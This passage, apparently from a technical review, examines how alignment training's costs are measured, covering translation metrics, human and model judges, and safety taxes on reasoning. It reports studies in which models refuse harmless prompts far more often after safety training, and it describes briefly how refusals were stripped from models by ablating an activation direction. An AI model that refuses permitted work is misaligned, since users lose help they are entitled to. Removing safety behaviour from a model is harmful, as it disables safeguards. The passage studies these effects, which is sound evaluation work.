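The training method, CPO, resembles DPO but drops the comparison with the starting model, which saves memory and time. For a source sentence $x$, a preferred translation $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a translation, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the first term responds to the gap between the two translations. The second term is ordinary supervised training on the preferred translation.

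The next table averages the results over five language pairs: English with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. COMET-22 uses the same references as BLEU.

| Direction and model | BLEU | COMET-22 | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out of English, before training | 31.87 | 87.00 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| Out of English, after DPO | 30.87 | 86.77 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| Out of English, after CPO | 27.03 | 87.74 | 85.74 | 94.05 |
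| Into English, before training | 35.82 | 84.59 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Into English, after DPO | 35.28 | 84.55 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| Into English, after CPO | 35.45 | 85.21 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

In translation from English, CPO lowered BLEU by almost 5 points but raised all three learned metrics. BLEU fell for each of the five target languages, by 3.8 to 6.1 points. A smaller ALMA model with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern. A researcher choosing among the three versions by BLEU would have kept the original model, because DPO scored lower and CPO much lower. CPO scored highest on the learned metrics.

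But the learned metrics KIWI-XXL and XCOMET don't provide independent evidence, because Xu and colleagues also used them to choose the training data. To address this, they repeated the training with data chosen using only one of the two metrics, and scores on both still rose by similar amounts. Scores on BLEURT, which belongs to a different family of metrics, also rose. They also argued that if a model could easily raise these scores without translating better, DPO and supervised training on the same data should have raised them too, but mostly did not for translation out of English. This last argument is weak, because CPO may be better than the other methods at learning whatever the data favor, including the metrics' biases.

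Four bilingual raters scored English translations of 400 Chinese sentences, produced before and after CPO, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each sentence had one rater, who saw the Chinese source and both translations in random order. The average rating rose from 4.86 before CPO to 5.16 after it, while BLEU for Chinese-to-English translation on the full test set fell from 25.46 to 23.23.

The paper's win rates count ties as wins for both models. Not counting ties as wins, raters preferred the post-CPO model's translation for 37.5% of sentences (about 150) and the earlier model's for 22.2% (89). A gap this large would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good, so the drop in BLEU on Chinese to English did not reflect worse translations. The larger drops in BLEU for translation from English into other languages probably didn't either, but no human ratings cover those directions.

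Xu and colleagues blame part of the disagreement on the references. In one example, the human reference leaves the abbreviation "CEP" unexplained, while ALMA and GPT-4 both write out the name of the electoral council. In the data they used to build the training set, KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's translations into English higher than the human reference 73% of the time, and XCOMET did so 60% of the time. For translations out of English, the figures were only 42% and 35%.

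Poor references can explain at most part of the drop in BLEU. BLEU fell by only 0.4 points for translation into English, where the references had the worst metric scores, but by 4.8 points for translation out of English. COMET-22 rose in both directions, even though it used the same references as BLEU. The larger problem seems to be that CPO taught the model to word its translations differently, which BLEU penalizes even when the reference is good.

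Xu and colleagues conclude that BLEU is still useful for checking that weak models basically work, but not for comparing strong ones. Their table supports the claim about weak models. Llama-2-13B, which had no special training for translation, scored below 3 BLEU when translating from English into Czech, Icelandic and Russian, and its scores on the learned metrics were also very low.

Later work on preference training for translation still relies on learned metrics. *CRPO* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for choosing more informative training pairs. It favors pairs in which the reward model scores one translation much higher but the language model assigns the other a higher probability. The paper evaluated the method with COMET and BLEURT rather than BLEU. This avoids penalizing a model for new wording, but it brings back the problem of circularity, because metrics from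 the COMET family were also used to score the candidate translations for training. A gain in BLEURT is therefore better evidence of improvement than a gain in COMET.

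## Human comparisons and language models as judges

BLEURT and COMET, like BLEU, estimate what people would think of a text. Researchers can also ask people directly by showing them outputs from before and after alignment training. When OpenAI's researchers did this in the summarization and InstructGPT studies, people preferred the newer models even though some overlap scores had barely changed or had fallen.

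People can compare two outputs directly without a reference text, so a correct answer isn't penalized for using different words. But human judges are expensive and often disagree, so many researchers now use a language model as the judge instead. A model judge can also be wrong, and its errors may favor one version of the model being tested.

### Designing the comparison

A sound comparison could work like this:

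1. Researchers choose prompts that represent the uses their claim covers, and decide in advance how large a loss they would accept.
2. Both versions answer the same prompts under the same settings.
3. A program removes the model names and shuffles the order within each pair. Raters may still recognize a version by its headings or warnings, so the blinding is imperfect.
4. Raters can call a tie. Without that option, small preferences about style decide between equally good answers.
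5. Raters judge correctness, completeness and tone separately before giving an overall preference. Otherwise a friendlier tone can hide a new factual error.
6. Researchers record the length of each answer and repeat the analysis on pairs of similar length.
7. At least two people rate some of the same pairs, to show how often human raters agree.

Using the same prompts for both versions of the model gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their quality. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found, using six sets of human translation ratings, that rating the two systems on different source texts would have raised the variance of the estimated difference by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

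Even so, a convincing result takes many ratings. If raters prefer the new version on 35% of 400 prompts, prefer the old one on 40%, and rate the rest as ties, the new version trails by 5 points. The 95% confidence interval is ±8.5 points, so the new version could be 13 points behind or slightly ahead. If the versions were equally good and a quarter of pairs were ties, researchers would need about 1,850 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that any deficit is below 5 points.

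Human checks are especially useful when the training reward doesn't measure writing quality. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. The team replaced the correct answer in each passage with another of the same type, such as a different person's name. The main reward depended only on whether the output contained the replacement and omitted the original, so clumsy or repetitive text could earn it. To limit this, the team added penalties for drifting from the starting model and for repeating the same strings. They also used human win rates to check fluency.

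### Safety training in six languages

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used pairwise comparisons to test whether safety training reduces the quality of answers more in some languages than in others. The researchers studied four open models but had no versions without safety training, so they used edited copies instead. Each copy was made by finding a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts and removing it from the weights. This suppresses refusals but leaves most other behavior intact.

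The prompts were harmless but looked dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The team took 100 English prompts from each of three benchmarks and had GPT-4o translate them into five other languages, for a total of 1,800. GPT-5-mini compared each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. "Safety Cost" is the paper's term for the edited copy's win rate, so 50% means no preference and a lower figure means the judge preferred the safety-trained version. The table averages the three benchmarks. The last two columns show how much higher the edited copy's win rate was in the other languages than in English.

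| Model | English (%) | Mean of the other five (%) | Difference (points) | Difference, similar lengths only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen3-32B (without reasoning) | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces quality more in other languages than in English. The table supports a difference in this direction for Qwen2.5 and Gemma, but not for Llama, and Qwen3 shows the reverse. The judge still preferred the safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma in all six languages, though by a smaller margin outside English.

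Some of this advantage may come from damage done by the edit. On a multilingual test of general ability, the edited Gemma scored 2.5 points lower than the original in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points lower in other languages. The greater damage outside English should have made the original's lead larger there, so it can't explain why the lead was smaller. On 300 ordinary prompts that don't resemble harmful requests, the difference between English and the other languages shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5.

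In another comparison, which didn't involve editing, the team trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. They added 20,000 more multilingual instructions for one version and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. In English, the judge preferred the version without safety data 57.9% of the time. With 300 prompts and a margin of error of at most 6 points, this is good evidence of a loss of quality on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

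But in the four other languages tested, the version without safety data won only 41.6% of the time on average. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the safety behavior didn't activate outside English. That would explain a tie, but not a win for the safety-trained version. The two sets of extra examples also came from different sources, so one set may have improved the model's writing more.

Refusals explained much of the pattern on the hardest benchmark but little of it on the other two. On one of these, OR-Bench, none of the safety-trained models refused more than 8% of prompts in any of the six languages. For pairs in which both versions answered, GPT-4.1 chose up to three reasons for each preference from a list with three groups:

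- Informativeness covers practical steps, examples and breadth.
- Presentation covers structure and tone.
- Integrity covers accuracy, suitable caveats, ethical framing and the absence of serious failures.

The most common reasons in GPT-4.1's explanations of its preferences were practical usefulness and breadth, followed by accuracy and clear structure. These explanations covered preferences in both directions, including the many comparisons that the safety-trained version won. The reasons therefore show which qualities separated the answers, but not that safety training reduced those qualities. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless take them as evidence that safety training suppresses depth and precision. To find out which qualities safety training reduced, researchers would have to count the reasons only for the comparisons that the safety-trained version lost.

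### What the judge has to decide

A single overall preference can hide opposite changes in different qualities. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) measured five qualities separately. It applied four methods to a LLaMA-7B model that had already had supervised fine-tuning: DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF), KTO (which needs only good-or-bad labels for single outputs) and ORPO (which combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning).

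Llama-3.1-70B judged most of the outputs for factuality, conciseness, safety and proactivity. A refusal counts as proactive if it offers a helpful alternative. Automatic measures scored the fifth quality, diversity, by how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ.

No method was best at everything. DPO and KTO best maintained factuality on unfamiliar prompts, but their answers were often less concise than the starting model's. DPO's long answers made it more proactive, while PPO best balanced proactivity and conciseness. On one set of harmful prompts, the starting model gave unsafe answers 57.9% of the time, compared with 12.6% after DPO and 39.0% after ORPO.

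Janiak and colleagues compared each version of the model with a fixed "gold" answer, not with the model before alignment training, and counted ties as successes. Their score can therefore miss declines that a direct comparison between the two versions could detect. It would not change if the old version beat the gold answer and the new one only tied with it, or if both versions lost but the new one was much worse.

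*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared original and aligned responses directly. Three pretrained models answered the prompts, and five other models rewrote the answers. A panel of three language models then chose the response free of harmful content from each pair, and a panel of three reward models scored the same pairs.

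On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the rewrites by an instruction-tuned Llama won 95.2% of comparisons when the panel of language models judged harm, but 75.3% when the panel of reward models scored them. A refusal contains no harmful content, so it could beat a correct and useful answer when judged on harm. A high win rate for harmlessness is therefore not evidence that the model preserved its quality.

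The judges within each panel also agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.28 for the language models and 0.43 for the reward models. Alpha can be low even when judges usually agree, if nearly all their choices go the same way. For example, two judges who independently choose the rewrite 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of pairs, but their alpha is about zero. In one test, the rewrites won every comparison by majority vote and alpha was −0.01. Papers should therefore also report how often the judges agreed.

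### Agreement with human raters

How often a model judge can agree with people depends on how often people agree with one another. In the 2020 summarization study, two labelers agreed on 71% of pairs from the supervised model but only 60% of pairs from the model trained with human feedback. In the InstructGPT study, labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Agreement can be much higher when answers are short and factual, as in the unlearning study, where six raters were unanimous on nearly 97% of answers.

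The model used earlier for labeler agreement gives a rough ceiling on how often a judge can agree with a labeler. If two labelers agree 71% of the time, each picks the better summary about 82% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with a labeler on about 82% of pairs. If labelers agree only 60% of the time, the ceiling is about 72%. Without knowing how often labelers agree with each other, it's hard to tell whether 75% agreement is a good result for a judge.

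To check GPT-5-mini's judgments, Yoon and colleagues recruited a native speaker of English, one of Korean and one of Chinese, and each rated about 100 pairs. GPT-5-mini agreed with the native speaker, including on ties, for 77% to 78% of pairs in each language. When neither called a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. This is encouraging, but with only one rater per language, the study can't show how often two native speakers would have agreed.

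Janiak and colleagues had three people rate 1,920 answers as either at least as good as the gold answer or worse, so random guessing would reach 50%.

| Quality | Agreement between people and the model judge (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Safety | 98.4 |
| Proactivity | 84.8 |
| Factuality | 77.6 |
| Conciseness | 63.2 |

The judge did worst on conciseness, which alignment training often changes. The answers in this check also came from four other models, including the judge itself, rather than from the models whose alignment methods the study compared. The judge's accuracy may be different on the compared models' answers.

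An overall agreement rate also doesn't show whether the errors favor one version. In the check by Yoon and colleagues, the judge and the human chose opposite winners on 20 of 292 pairs, and on another 47 only one of them called a tie. If all these disagreements had favored the same version, its win rate would have been 15 points too high. Some errors probably canceled out, but researchers should report how many favored each version.

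Model judges also had mixed results in the 2025 WMT competition, where GPT-4.1 beat BLEU at ranking translation systems but not at choosing between individual translations.

### Biases in model judges

Model judges may favor an answer because it comes first or second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) discusses this bias. If the new version always appears second, a preference for the second answer looks like an improvement. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Yoon and colleagues did, largely removes the problem. Randomizing the order also removes the bias on average but leaves more noise.

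Length is harder to control. Gemma's edited copy typically wrote English answers 29% shorter than the original's, while in other languages the lengths were nearly equal. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the difference between English and the other languages fell by about a third, from 19.3 to 13.3 points. Some of that reduction may reflect a bias toward long answers, but longer answers can also contain more useful information. The success of the longer-answer rule on Chatbot Arena is ambiguous for the same reason. Matching lengths also discarded a third of the pairs, possibly including those where the two versions differed most.

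A judge may also favor its own outputs, or text that resembles them. Janiak and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by choosing a judge much larger than the models it rated. But that judge, Llama-3.1-70B, had also written the gold answers it graded against on two of their three safety datasets, though people reviewed and corrected them. Yoon and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with GPT-5.2 and got average win rates within 2.5 points of GPT-5-mini's. However, both judges come from OpenAI and may share biases, so a model from another developer would have been a stronger check.

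These biases are a particular problem when measuring the effects of alignment training. Most model judges have had alignment training themselves, often on similar human preferences. If those preferences favor long answers with headings and a helpful tone, the training under test may teach the same style that the judge rewards. The problem is even more direct when the judge is a reward model, because developers train reward models to predict such preferences.

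Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, the new version is better on 10, worse on 20 and equally good on 70. An accurate judge would find 10 more losses than wins. If the judge prefers the new version's style and so gives it a fifth of the ties (14), the new version wins 24 comparisons and loses 20. The loss then looks like a gain, and using more prompts would only make the wrong result appear more certain.

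### Combining human ratings with automatic scores

Researchers can correct this kind of error by having people rate a random sample of the prompts. The method, called prediction-powered evaluation, uses an automatic metric on all the prompts and the human ratings to measure how far the metric is off. For the difference between the new version and the old one, the estimate is

$$\hat{\delta} = \lambda\,\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} + \left(\bar{h} - \lambda\,\bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

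Here $\bar{h}$ is the average difference in human ratings, and $\bar{f}_{\text{rated}}$ and $\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}}$ are the average differences in the metric on prompts with and without human ratings. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the metric contributes. When $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is the metric's average plus a correction measured on the rated prompts.

For example, suppose a model judge scores both versions out of 10 on 4,400 prompts, and people rate a random 400 of them. The judge scores the new version 0.50 points higher on the unrated prompts and 0.55 higher on the rated ones, but people score it 0.15 lower. With a weight of 1, the estimate is

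$$0.50 + (-0.15 - 0.55) = -0.20$$

The judge alone found an improvement, but the corrected estimate shows a loss.

The method can also give a more precise result than the human ratings alone. If the human and judge differences both have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.6 across prompts, the best weight is about 0.55. The human ratings alone give −0.15 ± 0.20, a range that includes zero. The combined estimate is −0.18 ± 0.16, which excludes zero. Getting the same precision from human ratings alone would take about 595 rated prompts instead of 400.

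When there are many more unrated prompts than rated ones, the method saves a share of human ratings approximately equal to the squared correlation between the human and metric differences. Gao and colleagues averaged this share over pairs of translation systems. The table shows the percentage of ratings saved on four of their six datasets.

| Translation data | BLEU | chrF | COMET | Best metric |
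| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to German, 2022 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 14.9 | 18.6 |

For English to German, a study that needs 1,000 human ratings would need about 987 with BLEU and 845 with the best metric. BLEU's result for English to Chinese may partly reflect how the program splits Chinese text, since a version that uses smaller word pieces saved 3.9% of the ratings. Even the best metrics saved less than a fifth, so they were far from replacing human raters.

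The correction works even if alignment training changes a model's style. If the new version adds a warning that lowers every ROUGE score by 5 points, the drop is the same on rated and unrated prompts, so it cancels out. Such a shift in the overlap score therefore can't bias the result, though the score may add almost no information.

Gao and colleagues also tested GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model to assess translations. When they used it alone, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. When they combined it with human ratings, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

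The method requires that the rated prompts be a random sample of the whole set. If people rate only the short answers, the correction may be wrong for the long ones. With very small samples, the standard test can also find differences that don't exist. In simulations with 20 rated items and no real difference, it did so up to 12.3% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, was more reliable. Researchers can use a pilot set of human ratings to estimate how much a metric is likely to reduce the number of ratings needed before deciding how many more to collect.

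## Task accuracy, text-prediction loss and other measures of the alignment tax

Researchers can measure many abilities without relying on the opinions of human raters or model judges. They can use a program to check whether a sum is right or whether code runs, or look at the probabilities that a model assigns to known text without having it write anything. Much recent work on the alignment tax relies on such measures. Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, they don't reward resemblance to a reference text, but each can miss losses that users would notice.

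### Tasks that a program can check

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which has 43,835 preference pairs. They then repeated the training with a random 5% of the pairs. The table shows the scores out of 100 on five tests.

| Test | Task | Before | After all pairs | After random 5% |
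| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 68.78 | 66.22 | 68.22 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice science questions | 83.62 | 81.57 | 83.11 |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit | 80.55 | 70.68 | 80.20 |
| HumanEval | Python functions that must pass tests | 66.46 | 62.80 | 59.15 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 84.91 | 76.27 | 83.17 |
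| Average | | 76.86 | 71.51 | 74.77 |

Training on all the pairs lowered the average by 5.35 points, and IFEval and GSM8K account for more than two thirds of the loss. A paper that tested only MMLU would have reported a tax half as large. The scoring method may partly explain the difference between tests. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options, so the model didn't have to write anything, while the other three tests require written output. Training that disrupts how a model writes out its working could therefore lower its GSM8K score a lot and barely change its MMLU score.

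When the model is trained on the random 5%, most of the apparent tax comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. The model solved 109 of them before training, 97 after training on that 5% and 103 after training on the full set. A twentieth of the data is unlikely to have damaged the model's coding twice as much as the full set did. Scores on so few problems probably vary by several points from one training run to the next, and the results have no error bars.

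The size of the tax also depends on the model and the data. The same training on all pairs lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average by only 2.31 points. Kim and colleagues also sorted the pairs by the difference in length between the two replies. Training on the fifth with the most similar lengths lowered Llama's average by 0.38 points, while training on the fifth with the largest differences lowered it by 2.19. Their selection method combines length with two other properties. Training on the 5% of pairs it selected kept Llama's average at 76.00, and the model learned the preferences at least as well as from all the pairs. But they tuned the method on held-out questions from the same five tests, so it may protect other abilities less well.

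ROUGE may ignore the difference between > and < in a database query. Researchers can instead run the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compare the results, so a correct query in an unusual form gets full credit. A wrong query can still pass by luck. For example, "over 30" and "30 or over" return the same employees if nobody is exactly 30, so it helps to use several databases. The SQL Create Context dataset, which Qi, Panda and colleagues used with ROUGE, has table definitions but no rows, so someone would first have to fill the tables.

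### Losses that an average hides

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a variant of DPO. In most preference pairs, the preferred response was a detailed financial analysis and the other was a shorter version without the figures and dates. Yuan ran the training with eight random seeds and tested the model on three tasks about company filings, with 160 items each.

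| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extract the company, section and date | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| Write a structured search command | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

The average over the three tasks falls by 11.4 points, which doesn't match the change on any of them. In a suite of ten tasks where the other nine held steady, the sorting loss would lower the average by 3 points. A 3-point loss on every task would lower it by the same amount, but in this case the model would be sorting more than a third of queries incorrectly.

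Before the main experiment, Yuan set a margin of 5 points and planned an equivalence test, which works like a non-inferiority test but also rules out large gains. Extraction passed the test, but the search commands narrowly failed because one of the two confidence intervals for the loss reached 5.31 points. Across the eight seeds, sorting accuracy after training ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%, so a study with a single run could have reported a loss of 17 points or 45.

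Scoring can penalize a change of wording even when a task has a definite answer. Partway through training, the model often wrote a section as "1" instead of "Item 1". Average extraction accuracy at that stage was 61.6% with strict matching and 98.8% when the program treated the two forms as equivalent. Strict matching would have falsely indicated a 37-point loss of accuracy, much as overlap scores produce false alarms when wording changes.

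An average can also mix safety gains with losses of ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama3.1-8B-Instruct supervised safety training followed by DPO. The model lost 2 points on MMLU and 24 on IFEval, yet they report an "average gain" of 19.74%, the mean relative change on ten tests. Four of the tests measure safety, and on one of these, WildChat, the score rose from 15.8 to 59.4, an increase of 276%. Without WildChat, the average would be a loss of 8.7%. The researchers also advise readers to consult the individual scores.

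Uneven changes are common in fine-tuning generally. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models separately on each of seven tasks, then ran nine unrelated tests on each of the 14 resulting models. Of the 126 results, 55 improved by at least 3 points and 30 fell by at least 3. An overall average could easily have shown no harm, even though 13 of the 14 models collapsed on at least one test.

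### The safety tax on reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and researchers worry that safety training disrupts it. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-instruct. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, using either DirectRefusal, a dataset with a short, fixed thought before each refusal, or SafeChain, which has long reasoning instead. AIME24 and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA has doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions.

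| Model | AIME24 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these problems than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, and almost a third of the answers were still harmful. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point drop after SafeChain means the model solved 9 instead of 12. The 43-point drop on MATH500 after DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance.

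DirectRefusal may have taught the model to think briefly about everything. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, so brevity can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues suspect that data close to a model's own style do less damage. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and training on it lowered a DeepSeek-based reasoning model's GPQA score by only 1 point, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

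*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning inevitably causes. Results from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, suggest that "inevitably" is too strong. They trained on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they computed two gradients, $g_s$ for safety and $g_r$ for reasoning. When the two conflicted, they removed the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

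$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

If the inner product $\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$ is positive or zero, the safety update doesn't directly work against reasoning, so the formula doesn't change it. If the inner product is negative, the formula subtracts just enough from the update to make the two directions perpendicular. This protects reasoning only approximately, for small steps and for the kinds of problem in the training data.

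Average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose by 1.45 points in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and by 0.49 points in the 14-billion-parameter model. It fell by 0.68 points in the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper describes the tax as effectively eliminated, but the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.76% to 33.73%. Gains on three other tests offset less than half of that drop, and averaging spread the rest over five tests. The paper's formula sets the tax to zero whenever performance rises, so the result depends on whether one applies it to each test or to the average. For this model, the tax is 0.68 points on the average and 6.03 points on LiveCodeBench.

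### Prediction loss and divergence from the starting model

Researchers can also check whether a model still predicts ordinary text as well as before. They take pretraining-style text that the model hasn't seen and compute its average loss per token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If the loss rises from 2.00 to 2.05, the model assigns about 5% less probability to each correct token on average. Nobody has to write questions or references for this test. Because every token is an observation, a few million tokens are enough to measure a very small change.

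Much of the change in text-prediction loss may be intended. After one exam question, a pretrained model predicts another question, whereas an assistant should predict an answer. Training a model to be an assistant can therefore raise its loss on exam papers without making it worse at anything users want. A model can also lose a skill such as long multiplication with almost no rise in loss, because only a tiny share of ordinary text requires it. And if developers mix pretraining text into alignment training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, they are directly training the model to lower this loss, so a low loss is weaker evidence that other abilities survived.

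A more focused version measures the probability that the model gives to correct answers to test questions. Yuan found that the average probability per token fell by 14% for extraction, 65% for search commands and 77% for sorting. Accuracy losses put the tasks in the same order but weren't proportional, at 3.5 points for search commands and 30 for sorting. A correct answer can lose most of its probability and still be the most likely one, so the measure can reveal weakening that accuracy doesn't yet show, but not how close the model is to making mistakes.

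These figures come from a model with uncompressed weights. With the compressed weights that Yuan used in training, and a slightly later starting point, the fall for search commands was only about 20%. Researchers who compare such figures need to use the same numerical format before and after training.

A related measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two versions' predictions with each other instead of with a text:

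$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{new}}(v)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(v)}{p_{\text{old}}(v)}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}(v)$ and $p_{\text{old}}(v)$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to $v$ as the next token, and the sum covers every possible next token. Researchers usually average the result over many positions in a text. It is zero only if the two models make identical predictions. It can't be negative, so it measures how much the model has changed but not whether it got better or worse.

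Suppose a model used to open 90% of its answers with "Sure" and 10% with "The", and training reverses these shares. The divergence at that token is 1.76. Suppose the model also used to give the right digit in a sum 95% of the time and a particular wrong one 5% of the time, and after training it gives each half the time. The divergence there is 0.83, so the harmless change of opening counts about twice as much as getting half of all sums wrong.

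In Yuan's results, a large change did little harm. By the end of training, the model gave the rejected texts about a million times less probability per token than at the start (again with compressed weights), but its extraction accuracy barely changed. A low divergence is more informative than a high one, since a model that has hardly changed can't have lost much on the prompts tested. But RLHF usually penalizes divergence, so a low value may only show that the developers set a strong penalty.

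### Variety, calibration and unnecessary refusals

A model can answer every question well and still have lost the ability to give varied answers. To measure variety, researchers sample several answers to the same prompt and compute how much they differ, for example by counting distinct n-grams or comparing meanings. Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety substantially compared with supervised fine-tuning.

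Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't measure a loss of variety. If one version of a model has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems on every attempt, and another always solves the same 50 and fails the rest, both score about 50% on a single attempt. With ten attempts at each problem, the first solves nearly all of them and the second still solves 50. But more variety isn't always better. Random text is extremely varied, and developers may want a model to refuse dangerous requests in much the same way each time.

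Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of a set of answers, about 90% of them should be right. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

This is the expected calibration error, where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the error on part of MMLU was 0.007 before alignment training and 0.074 after it, so the typical gap grew from under 1 percentage point to about 7. A user who relies on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would be worse off even if accuracy hadn't changed. But calibration alone doesn't measure ability, because a model that guesses among four options and always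 reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Researchers count unnecessary refusals by giving a model harmless prompts, including some that merely look dangerous, and recording how many it refuses. In the *SAVeR²* study, the 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.67% of these prompts across three tests before safety training and 47.67% afterward. Judging by its safety scores, this is the same version whose average accuracy fell by only 0.68 points. The accuracy tests contained mathematics, coding and knowledge questions, which gave the model little reason to refuse.

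When the team added harmless prompts to the training and rewarded helpful answers to them, the refusal rate fell to 22.33%, still almost five times the original. Other safety methods produced refusal rates from 2% to 65% on the same prompts. SafeChain had the 2% rate but averaged only 59 out of 100 on two safety tests, compared with 96 for the improved SAVeR² model. A model that never refuses would score perfectly on this measure, so the refusal rate means little unless researchers also report how the model handles harmful requests.

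### Lost or merely hidden

A lower score may mean that the model has lost an ability, or that it no longer shows the ability in the usual test. The difference matters to developers because a better prompt can fix the second problem. One way to check is to add worked examples to the prompt. In the InstructGPT study, such examples recovered most of the drop in question-answering scores for the version trained with pretraining data, but less of the drop for the version trained without it.

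Another way to test whether alignment training removed an ability is to fine-tune the model lightly, as in the relearning tests from unlearning research. If 100 examples restore the old score in the aligned model but hardly help a model that never had the ability, most of the ability was still there.

Varying the format of the test also helps. Askell and colleagues found that fairly superficial differences in formatting affected Lambada scores more than their alignment prompt did. The original dataset is in lower case, has spaces before punctuation and splits "didn't" into "did n't". A cleaned version has normal capitals and spacing, and a third version asks the model to fill in a blank. If a measured tax disappears in one of several reasonable formats, the model has kept the ability, though users who write in the other formats may still get worse answers.

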